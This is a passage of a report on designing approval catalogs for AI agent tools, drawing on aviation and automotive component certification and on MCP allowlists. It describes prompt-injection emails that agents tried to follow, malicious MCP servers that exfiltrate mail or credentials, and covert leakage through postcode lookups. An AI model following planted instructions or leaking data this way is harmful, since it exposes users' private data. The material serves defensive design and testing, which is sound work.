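Keeping a second approved mail server would also limit the worst case. If half the systems used each server and their faults were unrelated, a single fault could take down at most 150 systems. This is an exception to the rule of declining duplicates, which is borrowed from New Zealand's drug agency. A spare is useful when the first product can fail everywhere at once, but the owner has to review both servers and keep them up to date. For a job that only a few systems do, one server is probably enough.

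## What would a catalog for agent tools have to record and enforce?

The US aviation regulator approves many aircraft parts without approving their installation in any aircraft. Makers of electrical goods and cars have similar schemes. In all three, someone other than the part's maker has to check how the part will be used, which is the step AI catalogs most often lack.

### Approving a part without approving its use

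The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets minimum performance standards, called Technical Standard Orders, for articles such as cockpit instruments. A manufacturer whose design meets the standard can get authorisation to make the article. The FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* states that this authorisation is "not an approval to install and use the article in the aircraft". Anyone who wants to install it needs a separate approval and has to show that it meets the requirements for that model of aircraft.

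The manufacturer has to give installers enough information to judge this. Under the FAA's *Technical Standard Order Program* (2017), the limitations for electronic equipment should state which versions of other equipment it works with. If the manufacturer hasn't shown that the article will do its job once installed, the instructions should list the tests the installer still has to run. For software, the manufacturer should also supply a summary of known problems it hasn't fixed and a contact who can explain them.

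UL (2014), a company that tests products for safety, "lists" finished products and "recognises" components. It compares them to a car and an engine, since a good engine won't suit every car. A recognised component comes with conditions of acceptability. For a contactor, a type of electrical switch, these might include that only a factory may wire its terminals and that someone measures the gap between its live parts and the finished product's enclosure.

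When someone assembles an industrial control panel on site from UL-recognised components, UL tells inspectors to treat the panel as unlisted. Every part has a UL mark, but nobody has evaluated the panel as a whole. Likewise, the complaints assistant has five approved parts but hasn't been evaluated as a whole. According to UL Solutions' *The UL Component Recognition Classification*, designers can look up each component's conditions of use in a database, and using a component outside those conditions can void its certification.

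ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, allows a "safety element out of context", a part whose maker doesn't know which vehicle it will go into. The maker has to assume what the vehicle will need and how it will use the part, and records those assumptions in a safety manual. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, explains what the integrator, the company building the part into a vehicle, does next:

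1. It checks that the safety requirements the maker assumed match those of the actual vehicle.
2. It confirms that the vehicle meets every assumption about use.
3. If either check fails, it chooses another part or adds its own protection.
4. It makes sure the vehicle never calls functions of the part that it doesn't need.

The last step addresses the kind of problem that destroyed Ariane 5, whose navigation unit was running a routine the rocket did not need.

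Some assumptions are much easier to confirm than others. One in a list from Texas Instruments is that the customer connects pin 7 of a chip in a specified way, which an engineer can check in a minute. Another is that the customer follows every requirement in the data sheet. An AI catalog should aim for assumptions that are as easy to check as the one about pin 7.

None of these documents measures how many accidents the schemes prevent, so they are better evidence of what a catalog should record than of how much good it would do.

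### A complete entry for a mailbox server

The table shows a possible entry for the complaints office's mailbox server. The names, figures and test results are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `mailbox-reader` 2.3.1, running on the office's own machines | Installer |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the package, with a lock file for everything it depends on | Installer |
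| Tool descriptions | `search_mail`: "Find complaints containing the given words." `read_message`: "Return the text of one message." | Agent program, at every connection |
| Disabled functions | `send_message`, which comes with the package | Agent program; mail system |
| Permissions | Read one mailbox; connect only to the mail system; no access to other files | Mail system; isolated environment |
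| Data it may return | Sender, date and text, tagged "private" and "from strangers"; no attachments | Agent program |
| Assumed model and settings | Model M, October 2026 version; agent program 5.2; data-flow checks on | Installer |
| Approved use | Summarising complaints for staff, but not medical correspondence | Team's manager |
| Tests run | 200 searches with known answers, 194 correct; 300 emails with planted instructions, of which the agent tried to follow 6 and data-flow checks blocked all 6 | Reviewer, from the original results |
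| Not tested | Emails in languages other than English | Agent program holds such emails for a person |
| Known problems | Search misses words in scanned images | Team |
| Combinations not permitted | Any tool that can send text outside the office or save it where outsiders can read it | Installer |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or any change to the version, descriptions, model or agent program | Installer and agent program |
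| Owner | Head of customer systems | Catalog staff, twice a year |
| Recall contact | Security desk, day and night | Catalog staff, by a test call |

The entry bans combinations by what each tool can do rather than by product name, so it also covers tools that don't exist yet. The test results depend on the data-flow checks, without which six planted instructions might have succeeded. Even with the checks, zero successes in 300 tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%, and an attacker can keep trying by sending more emails.

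Model changes are the hardest condition to monitor. FINOS warns that providers may silently retrain a model or change its default settings, making it behave differently on the same inputs. When a provider doesn't offer fixed versions, the office could rerun the 300 emails every week and suspend the approval if the results get worse.

Not every update needs a full review. The FAA lets manufacturers make minor design changes without new approval if they can show that the article still meets the standard. But they should give the article a new part number if the change could affect how it is installed or used. A reworded tool description can change what an agent does, so a catalog should treat it as a new version even if the code is identical.

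### At installation, check the whole set

The installer can start by matching each component's assumptions to what the rest of the system provides. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, describes how to record these assumptions in contracts. A contract ⟨A, G⟩ means that the component guarantees G if its surroundings satisfy A. In a strong contract, the assumptions must hold wherever anyone uses the component. A weak contract adds guarantees for settings that satisfy further assumptions.

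For the mailbox server, a strong contract could assume that its mail account is read-only. A weak contract could assume that data-flow checks are on, and allow full messages only if they are. The installer would look for a setting or component that guarantees each assumption, and refuse to install the server if it found none for a strong assumption. Šljivo and colleagues demonstrated their method on software that positions the lifting arms of construction machines. They accept that some assumptions can't be written formally, so a person still has to check those.

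The installer then uses the closure calculation from Spera's proof to work out what the whole set can do together. P stands for reading private text, W for writing to any folder, N for sending data over the internet, and X for putting private text where outsiders can read it. Combining P with either W or N produces X, which is forbidden.

- The mailbox server (P) and the document server (W) reach X, so the installer refuses the pair.
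- If the office limits the document server to an internal reports folder, it no longer has W, and the pair passes.
- Adding the postcode skill (N) reaches X again, so the installer refuses the skill.

The office could replace the skill with one that accepts only a valid postcode. That would close the obvious leak but leave a narrow one, because an attacker could still encode data in the choice of postcodes. There are well over a million postcodes, so three lookups could encode a random eight-character password. The catalog's owner would have to decide whether to accept that risk, perhaps with a limit on lookups per task.

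Installation checks stop altered files, unmet assumptions and every combination listed as forbidden. They miss combinations nobody thought of, mistakes in the capability labels and harm that depends on the content of the data, such as a misleading report. The checks take very little computing time; the checker built by Wang and colleagues took under a millisecond. The main burden is the time people spend labeling tools accurately and ruling on exceptions.

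### At run time, limit what a bad component can do

Suppose a malicious release of the mailbox server gets past the reviewers. If it has its own read-only account, it can't send or delete mail. If it runs in an isolated environment that connects only to the mail system, it can't read the office's other passwords or contact its author. These limits would have greatly reduced the damage from the LiteLLM malware, which collected whatever credentials it could reach.

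Isolation would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the tool needed permission to send email and used that permission to send the secret copies. To stop them, the mail system itself would have had to restrict who could receive the tool's emails. Permissions therefore have to limit what a tool can do within each channel, as well as which channels it can use.

Data-flow control, such as CaMeL's policy checks, is meant to stop a planted instruction from making an agent send private text to an unapproved destination, even when every component works as designed. It does not catch corrupted summaries sent to the right destination, and it can greatly reduce the share of tasks an agent completes.

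The program that runs the agent also needs to check tool calls. Li and Gao studied four popular ones in 2025 and found that they ran whatever tool and inputs the model returned without verifying them. If two servers offered tools with the same name, the program could run the wrong one. A safer program would identify each tool by its server and name, and compare every call with the catalog entry. It would then block a call to `send_message` that didn't match the catalog, even if the model had been tricked into making it. These checks take engineering work and add a small delay to every call.

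### After release, report near misses and practise recalls

The FAA requires manufacturers to report any defect they determine could cause certain events, such as a fire or a flight control failure, even if no accident has happened. A catalog could similarly require teams to report blocked attempts to send private mail, which would reveal a problem before anyone lost data.

To make useful reports possible, the agent program should log each call's tool, the tool's version, the model, the data's tags, the destination and whether the call went ahead. For emails, the message's identifier is usually enough, and logging the full text would create another store of private data to protect.

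A catalog also needs two ways to remove a component. The FAA can cancel a standard, which ends new authorisations under it but leaves existing ones valid. It can also withdraw a particular authorisation, after which the manufacturer can no longer make the article under it. A catalog owner could close an outdated mail server to new systems while existing ones kept using it until its expiry date. A malicious server needs an immediate recall, in roughly this order:

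1. Block the component so that no agent can load it.
2. Revoke its passwords and keys, which cuts off copies that are already running.
3. Stop any remaining jobs that use it.
4. Search the logs for affected systems and the data they handled.
5. Warn those teams, and recheck other approvals that relied on the same evidence.

Blocking a tool alone can leave some copies running. Claude Code administrators can provide servers to all users and later remove them. According to Anthropic, an interactive session disconnects from a removed server once it reads the new settings, but an unattended run stays connected until it ends. Li and Gao found that an agent program might try to call a deleted tool because the conversation history still mentioned it.

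A recall protects people only after others have been harmed and somebody has noticed. If a report slightly understates complaints, the error could go unnoticed for months. The catalog's owner has to pay for secure log storage and on-call staff. The owner should also rehearse recalls, because an untested recall contact may not answer.

### What coding tools enforce at the end of 2026

Organisation-wide allowlists for MCP servers are now a standard feature of major coding tools. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced them for its Copilot assistant in August, and Claude Code has a similar system. Administrators can allow or block servers by web address, by the exact command that starts them, or by name. Both companies warn that matching by name is not a security control, because users choose the names.

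| Condition in the entry | What the MCP allowlists can enforce |
|---|---|
| Approved remote server | Yes, by web address |
| Approved local server | Yes, by exact command |
| Exact version | Only if the command includes the version number |
| Hash | Not part of the match |
| Unchanged tool descriptions | Not part of the match |
| No forbidden combinations | No, the lists judge each server separately |
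| Recall | Partly, through the block list |

The command `npx -y mailbox-reader` names a package but no version, so it would match the same allowlist entry before and after a malicious update. An administrator could instead allow only a small launcher that checks the server's hash before starting it, and store the launcher where users can't edit it. Anthropic says its command matching ignores environment variables, some of which can change what code a server loads. Administrators can lock those values by defining the server themselves.

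The two products also combine lists differently. In Copilot, a server must pass every layer of policy, so adding a layer can only narrow the choice, although administrators can let teams set their own lists on top of the baseline. In Claude Code, allowlists from different sources merge by default, so users can widen what the organisation permits by adding to their own lists, unless administrators switch on a separate lock.

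Whether an allowlist applies depends on which program a developer uses. GitHub enforces its new allowlists in the Copilot app, its command-line tool and the VS Code editor. An older control restricts developers to servers in a registry but checks only the servers' names or identifiers. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says that people can bypass this control by editing configuration files, and it recommends the new allowlists instead.

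Even an update to the agent program can weaken enforcement. Some administrators had used Claude Code's allowlist to block certain servers they had deployed centrally. Newer versions no longer check most centrally deployed servers against the allowlist, so Anthropic warns that the blocked ones will start loading after an upgrade, without notice to users. This is a good reason to record the agent program's version in each catalog entry. To test its strictest setup, Anthropic suggests trying to add an unapproved server and confirming that the program refuses.

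Registries make approved servers easy to find, but a registry and an allowlist can end up listing different servers if staff maintain them separately. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes a partial solution. An administrator allows servers in JFrog's catalog, which generates the settings that Claude Code enforces.

The government rules described earlier cover some of what these products leave out. NIST's authorisation of each federal system, for example, resembles aviation's separate approval for installation. But NIST's allowlist control covers software in general, so an agency could follow it fully without calculating what an agent's tools can do together.

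### Will people go around the catalog?

A catalog this thorough could drive people to unapproved tools. If a team has to wait a month for a tool that reads public weather data, somebody will probably connect one without asking. Blocking unapproved tools helps only where the organisation controls the software. The coding agent Cline, for example, lets administrators stop users from adding their own remote servers, but an employee can still use a different agent on a personal laptop.

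The best response is to match the amount of review to what an agent can do. Suppose that an organisation gets 100 requests a year and sorts them into four tiers, with these invented figures:

| What the whole agent can do | Review | Requests | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read public information | Software checks only | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Read private data, but send or save it nowhere | Software checks and one reviewer | 30 | 2 | 60 |
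| Write or send within the organisation | Tests with the team's own data as well | 15 | 8 | 120 |
| Send private data outside, spend money or run new code | Full review of the system | 5 | 40 | 200 |

Tiered review takes 380 hours, compared with 4,000 if every request got a full review. Half the teams wait only minutes, and more than half of the reviewers' time goes to the five riskiest agents.

The tier has to depend on the whole agent, because two low-risk tools can make a high-risk combination. It also has to account for agents that pass data to each other. Otherwise, a team could avoid review by splitting one agent into two. There is no direct evidence that tiers reduce the use of unapproved tools. But Google's experience is encouraging, because developers there rarely asked for exemptions once the approved libraries covered nearly everything they needed.

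### Will anyone read the conditions?

Long lists of conditions often go unread. ZVEI warns that engineers can easily overlook the work needed to integrate a ready-made safety element, even in an industry with trained safety staff. An office worker adding a mail tool is unlikely to be more careful.

Software can therefore enforce most conditions in the mailbox server's entry without anyone reading them. The installer checks the hash, the model and the combination of tools, and the mail system blocks sending. The agent program can enforce the warning about other languages by detecting a message in French, for example, and holding it for a person. Conditions that need human judgement, such as whether the agent will handle medical correspondence, should be few enough for the installer to present one at a time.

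Software checks can still frustrate people if they don't show why a tool was blocked. When an administrator turns off MCP servers in Claude Code, Anthropic notes that users' existing servers stop loading with no warning that policy is the reason. Someone who sees only that a tool has disappeared may assume it is broken and look for another. It would be better to tell users which condition failed and suggest the closest approved alternative.

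### A study that could measure the effect

An organisation with 60 teams could test such a catalog while introducing it by randomly dividing the teams into six groups of ten. All the groups would start under the existing rules, and one group would move to the catalog every two months. With one record per team for each two-month period, the organisation would have 210 records under each set of rules after 14 months. The random order stops cautious teams from choosing to switch first, and comparing groups in the same months removes the effect of company-wide changes such as a better model.

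Real incidents alone would be too rare to show whether the catalog reduces risk. If each system had a 4% chance of an incident in a year, the 300 systems would have about 14 incidents during the study. Even if the catalog halved the risk, the researchers might see seven incidents under the old rules and three or four under the new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They could get more data by planting harmless faults, such as:

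- an email that tells the agent to send a fake password to a test address
- a mail server whose tool description has changed since approval
- a request to install two tools that are forbidden together
- a practice recall, with a time limit for stopping every copy

Two faults per team in each two-month period would give 420 faults under each set of rules. If the old rules stopped 40% of them and the catalog stopped 55%, the difference would be 63 faults, more than four times the standard error if the faults are independent. Faults within a team are not fully independent, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker than that, but still far stronger than the evidence from incidents. People who didn't design the catalog should write the faults, or the test will cover only dangers the catalog's designers already had in mind.

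The researchers should report results both per system and per team, because teams that build more systems could face more total harm even if each system is safer. Both sets of results have to include unapproved tools.

A larger organisation could introduce the catalog in two steps, starting with a plain list of approved components and adding checks on combinations and data flow months later. If teams launched faster after the first step but didn't stop more faults until after the second, the safety would have come from the checks, while the list would only have reduced delays.
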